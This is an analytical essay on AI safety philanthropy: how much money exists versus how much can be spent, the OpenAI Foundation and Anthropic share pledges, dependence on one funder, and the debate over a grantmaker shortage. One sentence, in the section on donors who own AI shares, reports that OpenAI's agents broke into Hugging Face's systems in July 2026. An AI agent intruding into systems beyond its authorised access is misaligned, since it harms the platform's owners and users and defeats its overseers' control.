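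Todd illustrated the surplus with "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that 30 per cent of members worked in donor-funded jobs, at $100,000 each, and that donors could spend 2 per cent of their capital a year indefinitely. In 2015, with 2,500 people and $10 billion, salaries would have cost $75 million of the $200 million available each year, leaving $125 million unused. In 2021, with 7,500 people and $50 billion, they would have cost $225 million of $1 billion, leaving $775 million.

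New money was clearly behind this diagnosis, but Todd also had a narrower group of people in mind than in 2015. The movement now needed people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate grants. Todd typically valued one more good person in such a role at $3 million or more a year in donations, and often at more than $10 million. But for junior posts, Todd counted 40 suitable vacancies over two months, or about 240 a year, and guessed that about 1,000 people were looking for them. There were too few junior jobs partly because there were too few leaders to create them.

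*How to turn money into AI safety* (2021) applied similar reasoning to AI safety a month later. It set talent aside as a problem and argued that the field needed more training, vetting and research groups. A new hire needs supervision from someone the organisation already trusts, and a new group needs founders whose record will satisfy a funder. On this view, the field can grow only as fast as its existing groups produce these supervisors and founders.

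### FTX and the shortage of 2023

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year. It invited applications from anyone with a suitable project, and gave budgets to outside regranters, who could recommend grants to projects the fund's own small staff hadn't found. This came close to testing whether money was the bottleneck, and the money went out quickly, but the fund didn't last long enough for anyone to judge the results. FTX collapsed that November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and much of the money was missing. The fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received what the fund had promised them.

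Todd had warned that FTX's value could fall by 80 per cent in a crash. The 2021 estimates imply that its founders accounted for about $18 billion of the $46 billion. Subtracting that, and halving Good Ventures' share to allow for the fall in technology shares during 2022, leaves about $17 billion. By Todd's arithmetic, that would still supply about $350 million a year, compared with salaries of $225 million. The movement's donors still had money, but they could spend it on other causes or keep it, and much less of it was now within reach of a new AI safety project.

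People in the field felt short of money in 2023. One of them reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Center for AI Safety had stopped hiring for lack of funds, that the research nonprofit FAR AI could take on only one research engineer in the coming months, and that fewer than half of a recent MATS cohort had found funding for independent research. Others questioned whether this showed a harmful shortage. They argued that independent research is hard for beginners, so funders may be right to refuse many of them, and that a hiring freeze shows a harmful shortage only if the organisation does good work. The original writer then withdrew the firm conclusion that funding was the bottleneck.

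A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had raised its own bar, answered by going through the funders one at a time. The remarks about other funders were the manager's impressions, not their official explanations:

| Funder | What seemed to limit it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Money, and a clear strategy. Staff time and good applications had mattered more in the past |
| Open Philanthropy | Probably grantmaking capacity and strategy, though it might also be saving money for later |
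| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Difficulty hiring good grantmakers, and uncertainty among its donors |
| Other institutions | Too little technical knowledge, or too little nerve, to fund what Open Philanthropy had not |
| People earning to give | Possibly a fair amount of money, but no obvious place to send it |

The fund in the first row had enough donations to cover its best applications for some months, and its most urgent task was to find a new chair. With more money, it would mostly have supported existing grantees and independent researchers just below its funding threshold, and few new organisations. So it was funding-constrained, but extra donations would have gone to projects that its managers thought somewhat weaker.

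Open Philanthropy mattered far more because of its size, and it had one person making grants in technical AI safety. The three people who had covered the area in 2021 all left for other roles that year, including Nick Beckstead, who went on to run the Future Fund. Ajeya Cotra took over the grantmaking in late 2022 and almost immediately had to spend all the available time on emergency grants to organisations hurt by FTX's collapse. Normal grantmaking resumed only around the end of January 2023. The collapse therefore removed a large source of money and also occupied the person best placed to replace it.

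In October 2023 Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought more staff could readily double this. But both totals were considerably higher than those of the several years before, when Open Philanthropy had more staff on the work. A few large grants can move a lot of money without much staff time, so dollars per grantmaker is a poor measure of what another grantmaker would add. Cotra's argument is more convincing for small and new projects, which take longer to assess.

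New projects also faced obstacles besides limited staff time. Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for funding after FTX failed, and Cotra was very uncertain how to seed new research organisations. She said she would be excited to fund many projects, but that someone who started an organisation wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise money from her. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded the nonprofit Apollo Research, argued that the field needed more such organisations to employ the capable people it was turning away.

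### Gaps in a growing field

*Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* (2024) improved on the questions about recent hires by specifying both a period and a level of cost-effectiveness. It asked leaders of organisations that build up effective altruism how large a one-year grant they could use before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was then. The median answer was $5 million. However, the leaders were judging the value of their own organisations, and few people in that position would give a low figure.

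Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (January 2025) that the field had grown rapidly since the release of ChatGPT, and that funding hadn't kept up. Todd had just helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work. According to Todd, these included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital systems could be sentient, and the online rationality community around LessWrong.

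Todd was saying that the largest funder had left particular projects without support, not that donors as a group had too little money, so this isn't really a reversal of the 2015 argument. The gaps had different causes. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation, and foundations can't legally contribute to political campaigns. Some groups fell below Open Philanthropy's funding bar, perhaps wrongly. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because it had struggled for years to hire grantmakers for the area.

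A month later, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund appealed for applicants in *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025), writing that there had never been a better time to work on AI safety projects and that funders were willing to pay. Both accounts could be true, because a researcher whose proposal suited the funders' priorities had a good chance of support, while a conservative think tank might have had to look for a new donor.

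Open Philanthropy later accepted that its spending on AI safety had grown too slowly in 2024. In early 2025, it announced a public request for technical research proposals in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Whatever the cause, the slow spending left some nonprofits short of money. But if Todd was right about the hiring difficulties, another donor could have helped them either by funding the neglected projects directly or by helping to find and train grantmakers. Muehlhauser's 2026 appeal for grantmakers took up the second idea.

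## How much money there is and how much can be spent

In January 2025 Todd was looking for donors to support a few kinds of work that Good Ventures had dropped. By November 2026 newspapers were counting the money behind AI philanthropy in hundreds of billions of dollars, though very little of it could have paid a safety researcher's salary that month. Public discussion tends to run together four amounts:

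- Wealth is what a donor owns, at current prices.
- A pledge is the part of that wealth the donor promises to give away at some point.
- Available money is what the donor can legally and practically give this year.
- AI safety spending is what the donor pays out this year for AI safety in particular.

Donors usually pledge a small fraction of their wealth, a small fraction of what they pledge is available to spend now, and a small fraction of that goes to AI safety. Whether the field is short of money today depends on the last two amounts. Wealth and pledges only indicate how much money the field might receive later.

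### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and what it gives

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, shows how far apart these amounts can be.

| Amount | Size |
|---|---|
| Wealth at the end of 2025 | $167 billion |
| Pledge for curing disease and AI resilience, with no deadline | $25 billion |
| Grants approved from about April to early December 2026 | $1 billion |
| Money paid out over the same months | Several hundred million dollars |
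| AI resilience grants nearing completion in June 2026 | Over $130 million |
| AI model safety, one of four parts of AI resilience | Some part of that $130 million |

OpenAI's foundation now has more assets than any other American charity, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A tax filing that The New York Times obtained puts those assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave about $41 million to just over 200 organisations that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it owned.

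The foundation gave money away faster than the percentage suggests. In 2025 it gave away nearly three times the roughly $14 million it had in January, and it only received its stake when OpenAI restructured that October. Its grants had also grown quickly, from the $7.6 million that OpenAI reported for 2024. The OpenAI Foundation isn't classed as a private foundation, so it doesn't have to follow the American rule that private foundations distribute roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, which in its case would be over $8 billion.

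The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also hard to spend. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) describes the endowment as a single, illiquid stake in one company. The shares don't trade on any exchange, so the foundation needs buyers for them, or cash from OpenAI, before it can give on a large scale. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but hadn't decided on the timing.

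The figures for 2026 are a better test. OpenAI had said the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, reports that a spokesperson said in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. So the foundation seems to have met its target in approvals but not yet in payments.

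That $1 billion is the foundation's own total, and only about half of it is easy to trace. Inside Philanthropy's June list included $100 million for life sciences, $250 million for work on the economy, over $130 million for AI resilience and $9.5 million for community groups. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. These add up to about $540 million.

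The foundation uses "AI resilience" to mean work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. Zaremba, who leads the programme, divides this work in *Resilience in the age of AI* into defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba also promised more grants, so the June figure of $130 million is a minimum. It would be 13 per cent of the $1 billion.

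How much of the $130 million counts as AI safety depends on the definition. A broad definition includes preventing people from using AI to design pathogens or attack power grids, while a narrow one includes only model safety, where the foundation wants to support independent testing and alignment research. Zaremba gave no breakdown, but an equal split would put about $33 million into model safety. That would be a substantial sum for the field but about 0.02 per cent of the foundation's wealth.

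### What Anthropic's listing made available

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of donations, all consisting of Anthropic shares. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | When recipients could see money |
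|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their equity | $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027, if they choose to give |

The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Another widely quoted figure, $156 billion, was published by the technology news site TechCrunch. It covers the fund, the employees and the match but not the founders, and is based on a price of about $95 a share. Together the three sources hold about 3 billion shares, so a $1 change in the share price changes their total value by about $3 billion. The price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

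The Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, counting shares that people have a right to but haven't yet taken up. Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half, and the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so, unlike a private foundation, it doesn't have to distribute a minimum amount each year. Anthropic has promised more details about the fund's governance.

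About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for matching employees' stock pledges. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for every share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add $53 billion, or about $2.30 for each dollar pledged.

Most of these people can't give yet because of lock-ups, which prevent a rush of sales by stopping insiders from selling or giving away their shares for a set period after a listing. Most Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though the period could end sooner if the company publishes its first-quarter results before then. The founders must wait up to a year for most of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press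 report, says that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. A nonprofit that needs money in January therefore can't rely on these shares.

The founders' pledges are also uncertain because they aren't contracts. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents. The founders haven't settled how much to give in any year, or to whom, and they could legally change their minds. A charity therefore can't borrow against the pledges or rely on them to sign a lease.

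Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which delay spending in a different way. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that specialises in holding other people's donations. The donor puts in shares, gets a tax deduction immediately, and can recommend grants at any time. The donor can't take the shares back, but the law sets no deadline for the money to leave the account, so an employee could donate $5 million in May 2027 and recommend the first grant in 2035. Announcements of how much people have "given" would include the $5 million in 2027.

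### How much could go to AI safety

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Berger, of Coefficient Giving, later put the new giving at about $40 billion a year and compared it to the annual spending of four or five Gates Foundations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Berger's figure is a projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

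Both forecasts cover every cause these donors might support. AI safety would receive $400 million a year if it got 1 per cent of $40 billion, and $4 billion if it got 10 per cent. No published forecast establishes which share is closer to the truth, and the difference is larger than the field's entire current spending.

The employee programme allows a more concrete calculation, because donors have already set those shares aside. The table shows how much AI safety spending the $70 billion above could fund each year under different assumptions. The figures are illustrative and don't account for changes in the share price.

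| Share of the $70 billion granted each year | 5% of grants go to AI safety | 20% go to AI safety | 50% go to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $70 million | $280 million | $700 million |
| 5% | $175 million | $700 million | $1.75 billion |
| 10% | $350 million | $1.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

The smallest estimate is too little money to change the field much, while the largest would be several times what the biggest AI safety funder now gives. Which is closer to the truth depends on the donors' preferences and how quickly they act, which the headline totals don't show.

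AI safety may well receive a high share of this money, since many of these donors work on AI and took jobs at a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. They may also give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks that the sense of danger and promise around AI should make them act more urgently than earlier generations of technology billionaires, few of whom managed to give away most of their money.

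On the evidence so far, donors will probably also give to causes other than AI safety. Charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing to ask Anthropic's employees for money, and effective altruism, which influenced some of the donors, has long supported these causes. One of the founders is about to donate to a government savings scheme for American children. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on AI and the labour market, $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco area. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Only this last sum, 9 per cent of the $440 million total, supports AI safety as most people in the field would define it.

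That is weak evidence about what employees will do with their own shares, because a company has commercial and political reasons for its gifts that an individual doesn't. But it is a reason to be cautious about equating "Anthropic money" with "AI safety money".

### Money that outside groups can get now

Coefficient Giving is still the main source of funding. It expects to make around $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. Its technical AI safety grants, one part of its AI work, rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. This money is more readily available to outside groups than the larger sums above, because Coefficient Giving exists to make grants, but a project still has to meet the funding bar and get a grantmaker's attention.

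The expected $1 billion is also a forecast of grants approved, not money spent. Suppose a funder approves a three-year, $36 million grant to a nonprofit in December 2026. The funder may report the whole sum for 2026, but the nonprofit will spend perhaps $12 million a year from 2027 to 2029. When approvals rise quickly, spending lags behind, so adding up a year's grant announcements overstates how much work donors paid for that year.

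Governments spend most of their AI safety money on their own staff and work. Britain's AI Security Institute spends a large part of its £66 million a year on its own staff and testing. Outside researchers can apply for its grants, including through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from the government and its partners. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office mainly employ people to test models, develop standards or apply the law. Their spending can greatly affect what companies do, but it isn't a general source of grants for safety nonprofits.

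Companies spend heavily on their own safety teams, and outside groups can't apply for that money either. The figures for companies' outside commitments need careful reading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced $1 billion for cyberdefence, which is separate from the $1 billion that its foundation expected to invest over a year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the company's offer consists of AI tools, training and technical help, starting with organisations that run essential services in the United States. This might help a water company a great deal, but it doesn't give alignment research groups money to hire people.

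OpenAI is giving 14 outside policy projects a total of $1 million in cash, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to Semafor. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. Credits are worth their full price to a group that would otherwise have bought the same access, but much less to one that mainly needs another researcher. They may also cost the company less than their stated value.

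The amount that outside AI safety groups could realistically obtain in 2026 was probably somewhat over $1 billion, most of it through Coefficient Giving. The rest came from the OpenAI Foundation, smaller funds, government grants and individual donors. This estimate is rough because Coefficient Giving's figure is a forecast for all its AI work and some of the other amounts are unpublished. The total is less than 0.5 per cent of the combined value of the Anthropic shares described above.

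### Dependence on one funder

Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic funding in early 2025. It also covered around 80 per cent of many organisations' budgets, which Todd called "an extreme degree of centralisation".

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year, with $8 million coming from Good Ventures and $2 million from other donors. If Good Ventures withdrew, the other donors would have to give five times as much to keep the organisation at its present size. It might have to close even if they all thought its work was excellent. Its leaders know this when they decide which research to propose and which public criticisms to make, so Good Ventures can influence their choices without asking for anything.

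A single large funder also has advantages, because it can compare projects across the whole field, commit money for several years and avoid paying for the same work twice. A small donor who knows less may repeat the large funder's mistakes or fund projects it sensibly rejected. The case for more funders is strongest in fields like AI safety, where informed people disagree about what works, because a good idea can then get money if just one funder believes in it.

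Funding probably hasn't become much less concentrated since Todd wrote. Coefficient Giving's AI grants have grown very quickly, and in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was only beginning to give. Coefficient Giving's work for other donors spreads the financial risk, since one donor's losses no longer threaten every grant. It does less to diversify opinion, because the same staff still judge the projects. New donors from Anthropic could diversify both the sources of money and the opinions about what to fund, provided they don't all follow the same adviser's recommendations.

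### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some people in the field expect Anthropic's donors to favour technical research over campaigns to restrict or stop the development of advanced AI. They think the donors will assume that alignment is solvable, that companies like Anthropic should solve it, and that funding more research is the best way to help. Groups that think the companies should stop would then have the same budgets as before, even though the field as a whole had become much richer.

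This can happen even when donors are unselfish. Most people who believed that nobody should build more powerful AI would not have taken jobs at Anthropic, so that view is underrepresented among its staff. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has a financial interest, because a law that halved the value of AI companies would also halve the donor's charitable budget. Someone who sincerely wants to fund safety research might oppose the law for that reason alone.

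Moving the shares to a charity doesn't remove this problem. Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 he and Cari Tuna had transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. That addresses the suspicion that they might fund work to make themselves richer, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if the value of Anthropic's shares rises.

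Stan also argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If Stan is right, a fall in AI shares could leave fewer people to check what the companies are doing.

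The Redwood case is also evidence against the simplest version of the worry, because a funder whose main donors had invested in an AI company paid for a group able to investigate one. But the company under investigation was OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. A stricter test would be whether donors with Anthropic shares support people who embarrass Anthropic.

Anthropic funds Public First Action to promote policies that include transparency rules for AI companies, controls on chip exports, and targeted regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. It correctly argues that these positions mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. But they stop well short of a halt to development, and export controls would mainly hold back Chinese competitors. So the company is willing to pay for rules that bind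 it, but we can't tell from this whether its shareholders would pay for rules that seriously reduced its value.

The OpenAI Foundation has a structural conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, both have backgrounds in AI safety, and Christiano joined only in September 2026. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported that other nonprofits were worried about the foundation's independence. The overlap matters most for model safety grants, because the foundation wants to fund independent institutions that evaluate AI models, and an independent evaluator might conclude that OpenAI should delay a product.

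Tax law steers money away from political groups, as donors' own preferences may. Neither foundations nor donor-advised funds can pay for election campaigns, and the law restricts how they can support lobbying groups. An Anthropic employee who puts all their shares into a donor-advised fund to claim the tax deduction can't later use them to support a candidate, even if they come to think elections matter most. Political groups could therefore remain short of money even if research groups have plenty.

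Nobody can yet measure how strong the bias will be, because most of the shares haven't changed hands. Grants made after the lock-ups end will provide some evidence, particularly if they show whether groups that want to slow or stop AI development receive any money. Little funding for those groups wouldn't prove bias, since donors may have judged their plans to be weak. It would be stronger evidence if donors with AI shares turned down proposals that equally well-informed donors without such shares were keen to fund.

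## Grantmakers: finding and judging what to fund

Most of the money available to outside AI safety groups in 2026 had to go through a few dozen people. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, names staff time as the main thing keeping it from doing more in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Whether more grantmakers would help depends on what they spend their time on and how much of that work others could do.

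### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five usual stages:

1. An investigator, the grantmaker responsible for the grant, talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues. They can stop a weak idea before anyone asks the recipient for a budget.
2. The investigator studies the plan, what might go wrong, and what the recipient would do with grants of different sizes. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.
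3. The investigator writes a longer case for the grant, and senior staff decide, often within two weeks.
4. A separate team collects legal and payment details, and an outside body such as Good Ventures makes its own checks and pays.
5. The investigator asks for news of the project about every six months. If the grant is renewable, a new investigation begins as it nears its end.

More than 99.5 per cent of the grants that pass stage 3 eventually receive money, so nearly all the judging happens before then. The wait after approval is mostly for paperwork, so hiring more investigators wouldn't shorten it. In 2024 the median wait was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad.

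Investigators also have to disclose conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving may then tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. The choice depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer exists, and there may not be one for a technical question in a small field.

During 2026 the funder cut several steps. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so they presumably had less to check.

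### Why some dollars take more staff time than others

Renewals are usually the quickest way to give away a lot of money, because the investigator already knows the organisation. For a renewal, Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team asks for a two-year budget, a list of achievements, and goals for the next two years, according to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. In AI safety, two of the funder's grantmakers recently recommended a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. That was more than double what the funder had given Epoch in the previous four years.

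Applications from new people take more work per dollar, especially if the grants are small. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to a report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. That averages about $37,000 a grant. The fund accepted 37 per cent of applications, so it gave out an average of about $14,000 per application decided, including those it refused.

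Grantmakers can sometimes turn a small application into a large grant. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) describes how Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and both say they would probably not have been as ambitious without the grant.

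Active grantmaking takes the most time, partly because a grantmaker can plan a new organisation and then fail to find a founder for it. Coefficient Giving is trying to widen the search through *Project Tailwind*, which uses talent scouts, a public call for founders and a bounty for successful referrals.

No funder publishes the hours it spends on each kind of grant, so the figures below are invented. They illustrate how much the mix of work matters for a grantmaker with 1,500 hours a year for investigations.

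| Kind of grant | Size | Staff hours | Total one person could move in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | $10 million | 80 | $188 million |
| New application | $500,000 | 50 | $15 million |
| New organisation | $3 million | 600 | $7.5 million |

A grantmaker who switches from renewals to creating organisations will therefore grant far less money, even if the new work is more valuable. The new work also leads to further grants later, since an organisation that succeeds will need a renewal in a year or two.

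### The case made in 2026

Hazell and Muehlhauser argued in spring 2026 that AI safety had far too few grantmakers for the money they expected it to receive. Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

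In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the funder hired one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turned down an offer, the funder often had nobody else to hire. About a year before writing, Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration for one of these jobs.

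The best numerical evidence comes from Mendel's team, which funds technical research. It tripled its headcount in the year that its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. Mendel reports that the team thinks the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If so, there had been plenty more good projects to fund, and the team had lacked the staff to find them.

Without that last judgement, the figures show only that a bigger team can approve more grants. The funder was judging its own grants while recruiting, and many were less than a year old, too soon to know what most research would achieve.

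### What $1 billion a year would need

Giving away $1 billion a year would take 33 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 10 at $100 million each. Hazell thought the field already had at least 30, so by Muehlhauser's figures it had roughly enough people to distribute $1 billion, though not several billion. But Hazell also suggested that a grantmaker might have a budget of $10 million to $30 million a year, and at $10 million each, distributing $1 billion would take 100 people.

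Actual staffing varies even more than this. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists each funder's AI safety staff and how much it is expected to give that year. The list includes Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, and Manifund, a website for small grants. Many of the figures are guesses based on public information, and the staff numbers include people who don't investigate grants.

| Funder | Expected grants in 2026 | Staff | Grants per staff member |
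|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 1 | $6 million |

At these rates, the OpenAI Foundation could distribute $1 billion with eight people, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund would need more than 250. We can't infer from either number how many grantmakers the field should have, because a funder can always distribute more money per person by making larger grants or checking them less.

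These figures are all averages, but a funder deciding whether to hire needs to know the marginal product, which is how much total giving would change with one more grantmaker. Suppose ten grantmakers give away $300 million a year. An eleventh joins and takes over $30 million of renewals, which frees the others to find $8 million of good grants that nobody would otherwise have made. The new grantmaker handles $30 million, but total giving rises by only $8 million. If that $8 million would have gone out a year later anyway, the hire has only brought it forward, which may still matter a great deal to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

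An additional grantmaker can also add more than the average one, since a specialist can make it possible to fund a whole area. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that without him the funder would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those subjects much less well.

Mendel's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each additional investigator increases grants. The technical team had three investigators when he wrote. If it had started the year with one, grants rose by about $50 million for each person added, slightly more than the original investigator had handled alone. But some of the increase would have happened with fewer hires, because Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call for proposals and many more people were entering the field.

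The funder's later growth raises the same difficulty. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. It was hiring over this period, but it also made much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Part of the apparent shortage of people in the spring must have been due to a slow process.

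### Objections to the shortage

One commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, or $50 million in total. That is 5 per cent of a $1 billion budget, and fewer than two grantmakers could distribute it if each handled $30 million. Muehlhauser added that some such gaps might already have closed, because news of a large grant takes time to spread. Either way, filling gaps at well-known organisations takes few extra staff, so a large grantmaking team is justified only if it finds projects that most donors haven't heard of.

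The same commenter pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two looking into applications and then move millions of dollars. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that some of the fund's grants looked doubtful in light of private information, and that the new staff would mostly develop strategy and create organisations, whereas the fund almost entirely responds to applications. This is a reasonable answer, because temporary evaluators may be good at dividing money among existing groups and still have no time to start new ones. It also implies that Coefficient Giving could probably use temporary evaluators for part of its work.

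Another reader divided the field's estimated 1,400 workers by 50 grantmakers and got only 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations each, and companies or governments employ many of the workers anyway. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that much of the job is bringing in people who aren't yet among the 1,400. The reader objected that nearly anyone could count as a potential recruit, and thought the figures might equally mean that some grantmakers should do safety work themselves.

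The size of the budget supports the grantmaker's argument. At $0.3 million per person, $1 billion would employ about 3,300 people for a year, more than twice the estimated size of the field. Some of the money will pay for computing power or work in later years, but a funder can't spend that much every year without bringing in many new people. But the reader is right that somebody has to be willing to do the work, and a grantmaker who could lead a research group might be more useful doing that.

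Several people asked why the funder didn't investigate less. One commenter had the impression that AI safety funders had already relaxed their investigation standards over the previous year, and the changes Coefficient Giving announced in September went further. Larger grants justify more checking. If one proposal in five is worthless and an investigation would always expose it, investigating saves an average of $10,000 on a $50,000 grant and $2 million on a $10 million one. A few hours of checking would be enough for the small grant.

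This has limits. A bad project may do harm as well as waste money, and a commenter noted that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, even if the grants are small. Donors may also forbid certain uses of their money, so someone has to check that grants comply.

The angriest comments were about hiring. Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied, then told rejected candidates it had received over 1,500 applications. Asked why it didn't hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser said it sometimes did but wouldn't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers have little time. One reader suggested hiring more managers. Muehlhauser had said new graduates could do well as generalist grantmakers, and named four who had. A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

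Given the funder's own figures, its hiring standard is hard to understand. Suppose a manager who moves $50 million a year spends a fifth of the year supervising a new grantmaker, and so makes $10 million less in grants. If a good hire adds $30 million, a candidate half as productive adds $15 million and is still worth hiring. Leaving the post empty makes sense only if candidates just below the bar would add much less than $15 million, if their mistakes would do serious harm, or if even good hires add far less than $30 million. Mendel expected his team to lower its bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage. He admitted that the team might have the balance wrong.

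Mendel also said that so many applicants can yield so few hires because his team wanted people who could succeed as researchers, and most of those people would rather do research. Hazell found that many bright young people applied, but few applicants had the experience to manage others or plan a programme. Funders are also cautious about hiring because a busy manager is less likely to catch a grantmaker's mistakes than a researcher's, since colleagues can review research before it goes out.

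There may also be too few good projects to find. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held the team back, but said that when staff looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to fund. If that's still true, another person to judge applications would add little, and the case for hiring depends on whether active grantmaking works. One commenter doubted that it does, because they had found that most attempts to build up a field are hard, and asked for evidence before considering the job.

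The evidence so far is a few successes. Muehlhauser reports that much of the team's success came from people outside its existing networks who had built large organisations, and other grantmakers can name particular groups. Nobody has published a list of every attempt, including the failures, with the staff time each took. Such a list would do more to settle the dispute than another estimate of dollars per grantmaker.

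### Ways to manage with fewer full-time grantmakers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its evaluators how valuable each additional dollar would be to each organisation. Software uses their figures to simulate how the money would be divided, and the evaluators revise the figures as they discuss the applications. The donors similarly specify how much they want to rely on each evaluator.

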